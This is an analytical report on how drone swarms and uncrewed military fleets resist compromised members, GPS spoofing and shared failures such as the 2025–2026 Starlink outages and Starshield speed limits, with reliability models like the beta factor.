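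Wang and colleagues, in their work on securing swarms, explain that checking identities only when drones join is not enough, because an enemy may capture or hack a drone later. A compromised drone may also behave normally for a while to build trust. Wang's team proposes mixing real tasks with small tests, such as flying quickly to a given point, and lowering a drone's trust score if it arrives late or in the wrong place. In doubtful cases, its neighbours combine their own records of its behaviour, giving bad conduct more weight than good. A broken drone would probably fail such tests, but a well-controlled captured one might pass them and still send false reports.

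### Drones that do not exist

In a *Sybil attack*, one compromised drone sends messages under several invented identities. This is easiest in an open swarm, where drones can join during the mission without a key from a trusted authority. Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026) simulated the attack in *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, using teams mapping buildings, tunnels, forests and caves. The fake teammates sent invented scans that made unexplored space look finished, and claimed areas to explore so that the real drones went elsewhere. With eight fake identities added to a team of eight drones, an average of 25% of the space remained unexplored. In offices, where a few doorways lead to many rooms, the figure was 45%. No drone crashed or lost contact, so an operator could easily have thought the job was complete.

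The simplest defence compares the map data a drone receives with what it later sees. This restored exploration almost completely but left thousands of errors in the maps. Under a stricter rule, quarantine, a drone ignores an identity's data until it has seen a physical drone at the reported position, or until two teammates it has already seen confirm seeing one there. The last defence also matches each physical drone to only one identity, so a fake cannot pass as real by claiming a position right next to a real drone. The table shows the typical number of wrong map cells, each a 20 cm cube, with four fakes per compromised drone. Without an attack, about 60 cells were wrong.

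| Attack | No defence | Quarantine | Quarantine, one identity per body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fakes near the compromised drone | 18,726 | 61 | 60 |
| Fakes right beside real drones | 17,098 | 782 | 57 |
| Two compromised drones together | 35,486 | 1,386 | not reported |

Two compromised drones can probably act as the two witnesses for each other's fakes, which would explain the 1,386 errors. Teammates rejected an honest drone only twice in 2,350 missions. But the simulated drones always knew their own positions exactly, and real position errors would make it harder to match each physical drone to its identity. The compromised drone also never sent false data under its own name, an attack that signatures don't stop.

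### Accusations and votes

W-MSR limits the effect of false values but leaves the Byzantine drone in the group. A blocklist makes the other drones ignore it. In the protocol designed by Wardega and colleagues, a robot that catches another in a contradiction sends out a signed accusation, which the others pass on. In a search for a moving target, for example, a robot accuses a neighbour that reports the target at a spot the robot can see is empty.

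Byzantine robots can also make accusations, so the swarm cannot simply block every accused robot. If honest robots never make false accusations, at least one of the two robots involved in each accusation is Byzantine. Software on every robot therefore matches accusers with robots they accused, forming as many pairs as it can without using any robot twice, and blocks both members of each pair. In an example with seven robots, robots 1 and 6 were Byzantine. The software paired 1 with 0 and 6 with 3, so the swarm ignored reports from those four and used reports from the other three. Since every pair includes at least one Byzantine robot, the swarm never blocks more honest robots than there are Byzantine ones.

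In a simulation with 200 honest and 100 Byzantine robots, the honest ones blocked every Byzantine robot within a few hundred time steps and then tracked the target almost perfectly. With W-MSR on the same task, information about the target's movements could not spread when F = 100, and only part of the swarm followed the target when F = 15. The protocol also let 100 honest robots synchronise their clocks despite 45 Byzantine ones, but the clocks were up to 1,000 steps wrong until the blocking was complete. For aircraft flying close together, such a delay could matter more than the eventual recovery. The protocol also needs accusations that are always correct, which is hard to achieve with noisy sensors.

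Reputation systems reduce a robot's influence gradually. Strobel and colleagues gave robots digital tokens and made them pay a deposit for every report. Robots whose reports agreed with the group earned tokens, while Byzantine robots ran out and could no longer take part. The robots kept the accounts on a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can alter. The system worked with up to 24 physical ground robots that had to estimate how much of a floor was white.

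A Byzantine robot programmed to exploit the rules can evade such a system. The token scheme accepted any estimate within 10 percentage points of the group's. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) programmed robots to report 9 points too low. These robots slowly pulled the group's estimate down without any of their reports counting as an outlier. When half the robots were Byzantine from the start, the scheme failed even against crude false reports, because it rejected the honest newcomers.

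Zakir and colleagues instead let each robot judge the others by its own private criteria and vote on which should leave. A robot has to leave if at least half of the submitted lists name it. The most important rule was how soon newcomers could vote. In one simulation, the swarm started with 12 honest robots, and two Byzantine robots joined for every robot removed. When newcomers could vote after a single valid estimate, the Byzantine robots voted out the honest ones and took over completely. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates, the Byzantine share still peaked at 80%, but the honest voters brought it below a third in the final 15 minutes, when no new Byzantine robots were arriving.

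The swarm also expelled honest robots. The white tiles were clustered, so a robot with a working sensor could get an unusual reading because of where it was. The researchers then ran the takeover test with eight physical robots, and the results followed much the same pattern as in the simulations. They did only one physical run for each of the four settings, so these runs are more a demonstration than a measurement.

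### One wrong position, another drone's crash

All these defences rely on a drone contradicting the others or behaving suspiciously. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) studies a failure that can happen without either. Its SwarmFuzz tools use fuzzing, which means testing software with many different inputs until something goes wrong. They shift one simulated drone's GPS position by 5 or 10 m and search for cases where a *different* drone crashes or gets stuck.

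Each drone in these swarms balances three aims: reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying in formation. In one example, five drones are flying past an obstacle, and the fifth is about to pass it on the right when a false position makes the fourth drift away. The fifth drone's software tries to close the gap, and this pull towards the formation outweighs the push away from the obstacle, so the fifth drone hits the obstacle. The fourth drone is undamaged, and an investigator who examined only the wreck would find nothing wrong with the crashed drone's navigation.

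The table gives the share of simulated missions in which the newer tool found at least one such failure. Each combination had 100 missions, and none had a collision without the false position.

| Control software and GPS shift | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicsek, 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

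Larger swarms did worse because they started in a similar area to smaller ones, so their drones were closer together. Adding spare drones could increase this risk unless the swarm also spreads out. An older version of the tool found no failures in the Olfati-Saber software, which turned out to be the more vulnerable of the two, so a clean result from one testing tool is weak evidence that a swarm is safe.

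The tool searches for the worst timing, so these percentages are not the chance that a random GPS error causes a crash. The simulated attacker also knew the route, the obstacle's position and the control software. The simulations had no wind, and both programs relied on GPS alone to avoid collisions. Spoofing only one drone in a tight formation would be difficult in practice, but a faulty receiver might produce a similar error.

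Having the drones agree on positions does not prevent this failure, because they all receive the same wrong position for the affected drone. Signatures don't help either, because the drone itself sends the wrong position its receiver calculated. Many GPS checks ignore errors below 10 m, which are hard to distinguish from normal inaccuracy. Measuring the distances between drones by radio should reveal the error if it affects only one of them, but not if it shifts all their positions equally. Yao and colleagues recommend checking GPS against other sensors and allowing for sensor errors when setting the balance between keeping formation and avoiding collisions.

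### Few, and failing separately

These defences work only if most of the information is right. According to *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022), a basic assumption of algorithms like W-MSR is that the maximum number of malicious neighbours is known. Blocklists adapt to the actual number of malicious robots, but they still need enough honest robots to make accusations and pass them on.

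Designers can estimate F, the number of Byzantine drones a swarm should tolerate, if drones fail independently. Suppose each drone in a swarm of 20 has a 2% chance of becoming Byzantine during a mission. The chance that more than two do is about 0.7%, so F = 2 covers more than 99% of missions. If the 2% risk instead comes from a fault in software that all 20 share, either none of them or all 20 become Byzantine, and F = 2 provides no protection.

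Even a drone that escapes the shared fault may soon have a wrong value. If its value is 10 and four faulty neighbours all send 100, W-MSR with F = 1 discards one of the false values and averages the rest with the drone's own, giving (10 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 77.5 after one round. In a swarm that votes to expel outliers, the four faulty drones could expel the working one.

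## How can one shared service or software fault stop a whole fleet?

A fault in a service or program that every drone uses can stop a fleet even without an enemy attack. Between July and September 2025, three worldwide outages of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, disrupted Ukrainian units and a US Navy test. A Starlink terminal exchanges signals with a satellite passing overhead, which relays the traffic to ground stations connected to the internet. Terminals can switch between thousands of satellites, so losing one has little effect. But all terminals rely on the same core network, whose software identifies each terminal and routes its traffic.

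### Three Starlink outages in 2025

Starlink failed late in the evening of 24 July 2025, Kyiv time. SpaceX's Michael Nicolls blamed the "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network" (Protz, 2025, *Starlink back online overnight*). Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 10:41 p.m. that Starlink was down along the entire front (Hunder, 2025, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*). Service came back between about 12:35 and 1:05 a.m., after roughly two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units could do nothing to speed up the repair.

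Their drones still worked, and Brovdi said that combat missions went ahead without live video and that crews used strike drones for reconnaissance. This was possible because Ukrainian forces use Starlink mostly for communications and data, and less often to guide strikes, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). A crew that steers its drone by radio can keep flying during an outage, but headquarters and the artillery may no longer see what the drone sees. An artillery soldier quoted in *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) said that a live feed let the unit open fire within three to five minutes. Without it, the unit would have to wait for someone to pass on coordinates, and would shoot less accurately.

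Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that gathers video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, told Hunder that if the internet connection fails, "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". That is hard to reconcile with Brovdi's account unless Dmitriev meant units that use cloud services for command and video sharing. Neither man said how many missions failed or never took off, so the outage's military effect is unknown. Ukrainian officials said at the time that Russian troops also used Starlink widely on the front, so the outage probably disrupted both sides.

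The second outage left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour in August 2025. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) draws on internal Navy documents for this account and mentions no backup link that took over. The boats were undamaged, but their operators, unlike the Ukrainian crews, could not continue at reduced capacity. Intermittent Starlink failures had disrupted another series of Navy tests in the weeks before, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

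Starlink went down again along the Ukrainian front at 7:28 a.m. on 15 September and was gradually returning by 8:02. The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations* reports that users in Europe, Asia and North America also had problems. After the July outage, Nicolls had promised to find the root cause and prevent a recurrence. The September outage may have had a different cause, but it affected drone crews in much the same way.

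### Too many vehicles on one link

A shared service can also fail because the fleet overloads it. In April 2025 the US Navy tested uncrewed boats and flying drones together in California, and Starlink had trouble handling the amount of data needed to control them all. The Navy's safety report, which Jeans quotes, concluded that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat.

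Suppose the terminals in one area share 40 megabits per second and each vehicle sends 5 megabits per second of video. The link can carry video from eight vehicles. If sixteen share the link equally, each gets 2.5 megabits per second, and the video may become unusable for all of them. Extra vehicles usually protect a mission against losses, but here they cause the failure. A test with one or two vehicles would not reveal the problem.

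The operators can give some vehicles priority or have each send less data. Either way, someone must decide beforehand which information the mission can do without. If the boats send short position reports and transmit video only when they find something, many more can share the link. But they may all start sending video at the same time when they reach the target.

### Boats that rejected their orders

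The Navy boats that drifted in August had lost their connection, but during a May 2025 exercise off California, boats stopped because of their own software. The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) reported that these boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe. The boats relied on Lattice, a program from the US company Anduril that can direct many uncrewed vehicles at once.

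The Navy was trying to launch and recover more than 30 boats, and more than a dozen of them failed, according to the longer extract from the newspaper's report in *"Fake It till You Make It," Huh?* (2025). Some shortened versions of the report give the impression that 30 boats failed. For example, the blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* mentions an attempt to launch 30 boats and then says that "the boats" rejected their inputs.

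The fail-safe worked as intended, since a boat that stops is usually less dangerous than one that continues without valid orders. But more than a dozen boats stopped during the exercise, and they became a hazard to other vessels. Navy personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. Starlink users got their connection back when SpaceX repaired its network, but people had to collect each boat.

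Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that the company had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software's configuration was immediately corrected and checked. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. It is still unclear why some boats failed and others did not, but the sailors' warning suggests that the configuration may have been a cause.

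Anduril replied in a blog post that "we do fail … a lot" and that the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests (The Daily Upside, *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*). The company also suggested that the stories came from competitors. A spokesperson told Reuters that test failures are a natural and intentional part of development (*U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*). That is a fair defence of testing, and it is far better to find such a fault off California than in a war. But the share of failed tests is a poor measure of this risk, because an exercise that disables a dozen boats may count as one failed test, just like a flight that loses one drone.

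### When two companies' software meets

Two accidents that summer involved the connection between a boat's own control system and another company's autonomy software. On 23 June a support vessel was towing a drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies out to sea, with the drone boat's autonomy switched off. The drone boat suddenly accelerated, capsized the support vessel and threw its captain into the water.

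*The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, explains how this happened. An operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the boat's safety lock, and the autonomy software became active. The software, made by the defence company L3Harris, was programmed to keep the boat 80 metres away from every other object. The boat was still tied to the towing vessel, so it could not get that far away. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side, and the captain had no way to take control.

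The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) instead describes the mistake as a command that turned the engine on. Both descriptions could fit the same event, because removing the lock allowed the autonomy software to use the engine. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company and that its software had proved able to control equipment from different manufacturers. Engineers then added a physical button to the boats to block such accidental commands and made the current mode easier to see. Because no remote message can press the button, a bad command sent to twenty boats would not affect any boat whose button was still in the safe position.

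In July a boat apparently made by Saronic stopped unexpectedly during another test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a BlackSea boat hit it at speed, rode over its deck and fell back into the water. Jeans reported in August 2025 that a person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a combination of faulty software and human error. One problem was that the boats' own systems had failed to communicate properly with the external autonomy software.

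The collision shows how a stopped vehicle can endanger others that still work, but it involved only two boats and is not an example of a fault spreading through a fleet. If the moving boat relied on the stationary one to report its position or get out of the way, it needed another way to detect it, such as its own camera or radar. Neither company commented, and it is unclear from public accounts whether the moving boat's sensors detected the stationary one.

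The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which provided autonomy software for some of the boats. A pause like this protects a force from software it does not trust, but it may also delay repairs and improvements to every boat that uses the software, even if they come from several manufacturers.

### Updates and settings

Manufacturers can change the software on a whole fleet within hours, and Anduril's spokesperson told Reuters that its teams "push software updates in real time". Fast updates are a great advantage when an enemy introduces a new kind of jamming, but the same process can install a fault on every drone just as quickly.

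Testing an update on part of the fleet first reduces the risk. Suppose a new version makes a drone fail on 5% of its flights. The chance that ten trial flights all succeed, and the faulty version then goes to everyone, is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 60 trial flights, the chance is about 5%. Releasing the update in stages also keeps some drones on the old version, and they can continue the mission if the new version fails. But those drones wait longer for protection against the new jamming, and the two versions must be able to work together.

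Even a long trial may miss the faults most likely to stop a whole fleet. A fault that appears only on a certain date, or after a drone crosses a certain line on the map, will not occur in 60 flights at the wrong time and place, but it can later affect every drone on the same day. To find such faults, trial flights have to include the conditions of the real mission and the full number of vehicles.

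Settings deserve the same care as code, because one wrong value can make a program fail even if the code has no faults. A *configuration file* is a list of values that a program reads when it starts, such as the area where a drone may operate, how long it waits before treating its link as lost, or which control station's orders it accepts. If a technician enters the wrong control station and copies the file to twenty boats, all twenty may reject genuine orders. They may also reject the corrected file, because it comes from a station that isn't in their settings. Somebody would then have to connect to each boat directly.

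The boats that failed in May 2025 could have failed this way, but nobody has published the cause in that much detail. Designers can guard against this kind of failure by storing the last working settings on board and having the vehicle restore them if it receives no valid command within a few minutes of a change. This safeguard is also shared software, so it needs testing too.

A fleet can also stop working because a supplier changes software that the fleet's owner never sees. The core network that failed in July 2025 ran on SpaceX's computers. An armed force could test every update to its drones and refuse all changes before a mission, and still lose contact because of a change to its supplier's software.

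### Access as a setting

The supplier also controls who may use the service. In February 2026 SpaceX blocked unregistered Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using in occupied parts of Ukraine. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) attributes the restrictions to a system that Rubikon, a special drone unit of the Russian defence ministry, had set up in late 2025. It used drones guided by live video to attack moving vehicles on the Pokrovsk-Dnipro road, the Ukrainian army's main supply route in the western Donbas.

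The measures had more than one part, which may explain why accounts date them differently. Meduza mentions speed limits that began in early 2026. In Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), Kirill Lyukov of the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army, says the speed limit came after the block. Terminals then lost their connection at an average of just over 70 km/h. Terminals on lorries or at command posts could still work within that limit, but most fixed-wing drones have to fly faster, so it also hindered anyone who had got round the block.

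Russian drones could still use their mesh radios, which do not need SpaceX's permission but depend on a chain of relays.

Ukrainian drones kept their satellite connection at high speed because the Ukrainian military had accounts that were exempt from the limit. These accounts were with Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments. Starshield uses the same satellites as Starlink, but the US Department of Defense manages it. The arrangement worked well against Russia, but it also meant that a change to the exemption could slow down drones across the Ukrainian armed forces even if nobody touched the terminals.

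### The speed limits of October 2026

At 1:43 a.m. on 14 October 2026, Ukrainian Starlink terminals began losing their connection above 60 km/h, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit*. They had previously stayed connected at speeds approaching 470 km/h. At 8:13 p.m. Ukrainian operators confirmed that the limit had risen to 161 km/h (100 mph), where it stayed until 24 October.

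At first, units could not tell what the speed limit was. Some reported losing contact at 72 km/h and others at 110 or 161. UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian state, explains that the connection dropped two or three minutes after a drone exceeded the limit. A drone that was speeding up would therefore be flying much faster when it lost contact. At 180 km/h, a drone would cover 6 to 9 km in those two or three minutes.

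The 60–80 km/h limit probably came first, although Meduza puts it on the second day, after a limit of 160 km/h on the first. UNITED24 Media's exact times fit Militarnyi's account better. They also fit a statement on 15 October by a person in Ukraine's defence ministry that terminals now worked up to 160 km/h.

Kuragina reports that on the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71% below the previous month's average. The figure comes from Oko Gora, a project that analyses public information, and covers only one day. Other conditions, such as the weather, may have contributed to the drop. Recorded hits may also have fallen more than actual hits, because a drone that loses its connection cannot send back video of what it struck.

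One Ukrainian commander reported losing more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that the 7th Air Assault Corps cancelled some missions. Cook writes that even the higher speed limit halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. A drone that used to fly at 320 km/h needed 75 minutes instead of 38 to reach a target 200 km away, which gave Russian gun crews twice as long to shoot it down.

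The limit applied only to fast-moving Starshield terminals, probably a small minority of the Starlink terminals in Ukraine, so command posts, slow vehicles and radio-controlled drones could carry on much as before. By Kuragina's account, a new contract in December 2024 brought the number of Starshield terminals in Ukraine to about 3,000, while the country had around 160,000 Starlink terminals in total in early 2025. The Starshield number may have grown since. The restriction still did serious damage because the drones that carried out strikes 50 to 300 km away depended on Starshield terminals.

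The effect on air defence seems to have been smaller. Ukraine uses Starshield to steer interceptor drones into Russia's jet-powered attack drones, which a slow interceptor cannot catch. *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports a finding by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, that the interception rate for jet drones fell only from 77% to about 74%. Ukraine can also shoot at these drones with guns and missiles, which may explain why the rate fell so little.

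### Who gave the order?

Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House but did not say who had made the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). President Trump was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official replied that "no such request was ever made by the president", which leaves open whether someone else made it. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the US military or the president decides on any limits to Starshield.

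Lyukov suspected political pressure but did not rule out a software fault. A drone crew cannot easily tell the two apart, because in both cases a working terminal loses its connection without warning. A crew may reasonably wait for a fault to pass, as the one in July 2025 did, but a political dispute could last weeks.

President Zelensky said on 12 November that the restrictions were back along the front line and in occupied territory. A few days later, he blamed them for many of the Russian strikes reaching electricity substations, in a statement quoted in *Starshield restrictions hamper Ukraine's ability to defend energy infrastructure from Russian drones* (Taradiuk, 2026). The October interception figures suggest a more modest effect, but they cover an earlier period and all targets, so they do not show whether substations suffered more in November.

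Zelensky said SpaceX had told Ukraine that no restrictions were in place and that any problems were technical, but he did not believe it. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites two military sources. One said the limits applied only over occupied land and saw this as proof of a political decision. The other said some strike missions had suffered extremely high losses and commanders had cancelled others. A limit that follows the boundary of occupied territory does look more like a deliberate setting than a random fault, though it might also be left over from the measures against Russian drones. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the dispute over who had imposed the limit was still unresolved on 2 December.

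Several parties could have interrupted Ukraine's Starshield service. Militarnyi reports that Germany pays for the contract, which runs until April 2027. The US Department of Defense manages the service, and SpaceX operates the satellites. Ukraine's access therefore depends on German budget decisions, US political decisions and SpaceX's technical performance, none of which Ukraine controls.

### Why accept dependence on one provider?

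Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, thinks the benefits of Starlink outweigh the risk that an outage will disrupt a future military operation. Starlink is cheap and commercially available, and Clark told Jeans that users put up with its weaknesses because of "the benefits you get from the ubiquity it provides". Hunder notes that it has also resisted jamming and spying well in Ukraine. Destroying 100 of its nearly 10,000 satellites would remove only about 1% of them.

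The record of accidental outages supports Clark's view. The table compares them with the speed limits.

| Disruption | Type | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Worldwide outage | About 2.5 hours |
| August 2025 | Worldwide outage | Almost 1 hour in the Navy test |
| September 2025 | Worldwide outage | 34 minutes until service began to return |
| October 2026 | Speed limit for Ukraine | 10 days |
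| From November 2026 | Speed limit for Ukraine | At least 20 days |

The three outages add up to about 4 hours. If they were the only ones that year, Starlink worked more than 99.9% of the time, and a three-hour mission starting at a random moment had about a 1 in 670 chance of overlapping with one. Few radio links near the front are nearly as reliable. A commander who gave up Starlink to avoid that risk would probably lose more missions to jamming and the shorter range of other links.

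But the average of one interrupted mission in 670 does not show how bad the worst day could be, because an outage interrupts every mission in the air at the same time, including any large attack that a force has prepared for months. Having thousands of satellites does not prevent this, because the extra satellites protect against the loss of individual ones, not against a fault in the software they all share.

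The speed limits are harder to fit into Clark's argument. They applied for at least 30 of the 49 days from 14 October to 2 December, many times longer than all three outages together. If the officials who spoke to Reuters are right, the limits came from a dispute over how Ukraine was fighting. A user would then be most likely to lose the service when it does something the provider's government opposes, and past reliability is a poor guide to that risk.

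The risk of losing access differs from country to country. The US Navy has little reason to fear that Washington will restrict its Starshield accounts, but it still depends on one company, SpaceX. According to Jeans, Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory, and Democratic lawmakers have warned the Pentagon about relying on SpaceX. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, replied that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems", but some of those may also depend on SpaceX. The US Space Force has repeatedly moved launches of GPS satellites to SpaceX rockets because of problems with a competitor's. GPS satellites already in orbit don't need SpaceX, but the Space Force increasingly relies on the company to launch their replacements.

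There may also be no comparable service. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Jeans that without Starlink the US government would have no global communications network in low orbit. Kuragina concludes that Ukraine has no full alternative to Starshield and would need years to build its own satellite network. If Ukraine had refused to depend on SpaceX, it would have had to give up most of the strikes its drones carried out far behind the front from the spring of 2026.

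It was therefore reasonable to depend on Starlink, provided that units prepared to fight without it. Some had, including a battalion of Ukraine's 59th Brigade, which told Militarnyi that "sooner or later this day would come" and that it also had systems that did not need Starlink. The battalion described the situation as complex but under control.

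## How much protection do spare links and varied equipment give?

Redundancy means having spares, and diversity means having spares that do not fail for the same reason. A unit that keeps a radio relay ready in case Starlink fails has both. A second Starlink terminal would provide only redundancy. It would help if shrapnel hit the first one, but both would lose their connection if the whole service went down.

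Engineers in the nuclear and railway industries put a number on this difference with the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, traces it to the nuclear industry in 1974 and calls it the most widely adopted model of its kind. Suppose each copy of a component fails with probability p. A share β (beta) of those failures comes from causes that stop every copy at once, and the rest happen separately. The chance of losing all n copies is then about:

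βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Here, βp is the chance that a shared cause stops all the copies, and ((1 − β)p)ⁿ is the chance that they all fail separately on the same mission. The table gives the chance of losing every link when each link fails on 10% of missions.

| Number of links | Independent links | β = 1% | β = 10% | β = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
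| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If β is 10%, two links fail together on 1.8% of missions, almost twice as often as independent links would. A third link lowers the figure to 1.1%, but more links cannot bring it below βp, which is 1%. A fourth link therefore adds almost no protection, while halving β to 5% with three links would cut the figure to 0.6%. This is why Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that shared causes can undo the effect of redundancy.

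Engineers rarely have enough accident records to calculate β, so many estimate it with a checklist from IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The checklist has 37 questions covering eight kinds of protective measure, and the total score gives β. Govardhan Rao compared it with past railway incidents and found that most shared failures came from the way people operated the equipment, while the checklist concentrates on design. Drone units could easily have the same problem, because a technician may enter the same wrong setting in two radios even if they come from different manufacturers.

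An enemy who can adapt makes β even harder to estimate. If defenders notice that drones switch to a backup frequency, they can buy jammers for that frequency too, and β rises even though the drones haven't changed. The model also assumes that a shared cause stops either every copy or none, so it does not fit a jammer that blocks two links out of three. Other models allow for partial failures but need more data. For drones, the formula is therefore most useful for showing when another spare would be a waste of money.

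### Software written independently

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether programmers working separately make different mistakes. Students at two US universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same test case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. Different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

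Varied software is still safer than identical software, because identical copies make the same mistake when given the same input. But if two autopilots each fail on 1% of missions, their manufacturer cannot multiply the two rates and promise that both will fail together on only one mission in 10,000. If joint failures were ten times as common as that, as in the experiment, they would happen on one mission in 1,000.

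*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta-factor model to software in digital control systems. It describes a common-cause failure as having a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which connects that cause to several components. In a drone fleet, the cause might be a bug and the coupling the update that installs it on every drone. An operator that cannot afford two sets of software can still weaken the coupling by releasing updates in stages.

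### Other radios, other satellites

A second radio band is usually the cheapest spare link, but it gives more protection if it is far in frequency from the first. The two main bands of 2023, 868 and 915 MHz, are so close together that one jamming antenna can cover both. A 400 MHz radio forces the enemy to use another antenna and either buy more power or split its existing power between the bands.

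Both radios still depend on the same crew, and often on the same mast and battery. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, reports that pilots of first-person-view drones must stay in one place while flying and that the enemy can find and strike them. A reconnaissance drone team's equipment weighs up to 1.5 tonnes, so the team cannot leave quickly. One shell can therefore cut every link at once, even if the radios use widely separated frequencies.

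Some drones use mobile phone networks instead. Molloy describes a growing number that carry Ukrainian SIM cards, and Russian sources say Russia has used such cards on "motherships", large drones that carry smaller ones towards the target. This avoids jammers aimed at the usual control bands, but it makes Russian drones dependent on networks that Ukrainian companies run. Shutting those networks down, however, would also cut off Ukrainian soldiers and civilians.

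Russia's experience with Starlink shows why a force needs its second satellite service before it loses the first. When SpaceX blocked Russian terminals in February 2026, the commander of a Ukrainian drone brigade expected Russia to spend about six months looking for an alternative, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). Russia was testing a communications system in the stratosphere and planned to start launching its own low-orbit Rassvet satellites. One Russian military blogger called the first launch only the "first step" towards a large network.

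Ukraine would have to choose a second provider based on which failure it most wants to guard against. Another US company could keep drones connected during a fault in SpaceX's software, but the US government might restrict both companies. A provider outside the United States could help in both cases, if it had enough capacity and terminals small enough for drones.

### Relays on long-range drones

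Russia already had one alternative, mesh modems, which its developers were fitting to Shahed-type drones by October 2025 after trying them on cheaper Gerbera drones. The modems relay signals between drones, so an operator can still steer one that has lost direct contact. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said Russia used a group of these drones in the strike near Ternivka on 1 February 2026 that hit a bus carrying miners and killed at least 12 people.

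The relays are drones themselves and can be shot down. Molloy puts Ukraine's interception rate for Shahed-type drones at 92% in May 2026. Suppose a drone can reach its operator only through three others, and defenders have already destroyed half the group at random. The chance that all three relays survive is 0.5³, or 12.5%. With four separate chains of three relays, the chance that at least one chain survives is 1 − 0.875⁴, or 41%. More chains would raise that figure, but they would all end at the same control point and probably use the same type of modem, so losing the control point or a fault shared by the modems could still disable every chain.

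Mesh control also requires many modem-equipped drones in the air at once, and Russia does not fit modems to every type. The Institute for the Study of War therefore doubted that relays could restore the precise strikes that Starlink had allowed in January. A pro-Kremlin blogger expected attacks on energy and industrial sites to continue but thought that moving targets, such as rocket launchers, would be harder to hit. Within weeks of the block, a spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces reported fewer strikes by first-person-view drones around Zaporizhzhia and more glide bombs. Russia's spare links and weapons kept its campaign going but could not fully replace Starlink.

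### Cable instead of radio

A fibre-optic drone communicates through a glass fibre instead of by radio. The fibre unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies, carrying orders to the drone and video back to the operator. Jammers cannot block this link, and hills and basement walls do not weaken it. Soldiers have flown such drones down stairwells and through tunnels, where a radio drone would lose its signal. The drones can also land beside a road and wait for a vehicle.

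Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that most Ukrainian units flew these drones 15 to 25 km in January 2026. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) records that by April Robert Tollast had told reporters of cables as long as 50 km, and Molloy reports that Russia may be reaching 65 km. These distances are measured from the pilot, so if the threat of attack keeps a pilot 12 km behind the front, a 20 km cable reaches at most 8 km beyond it.

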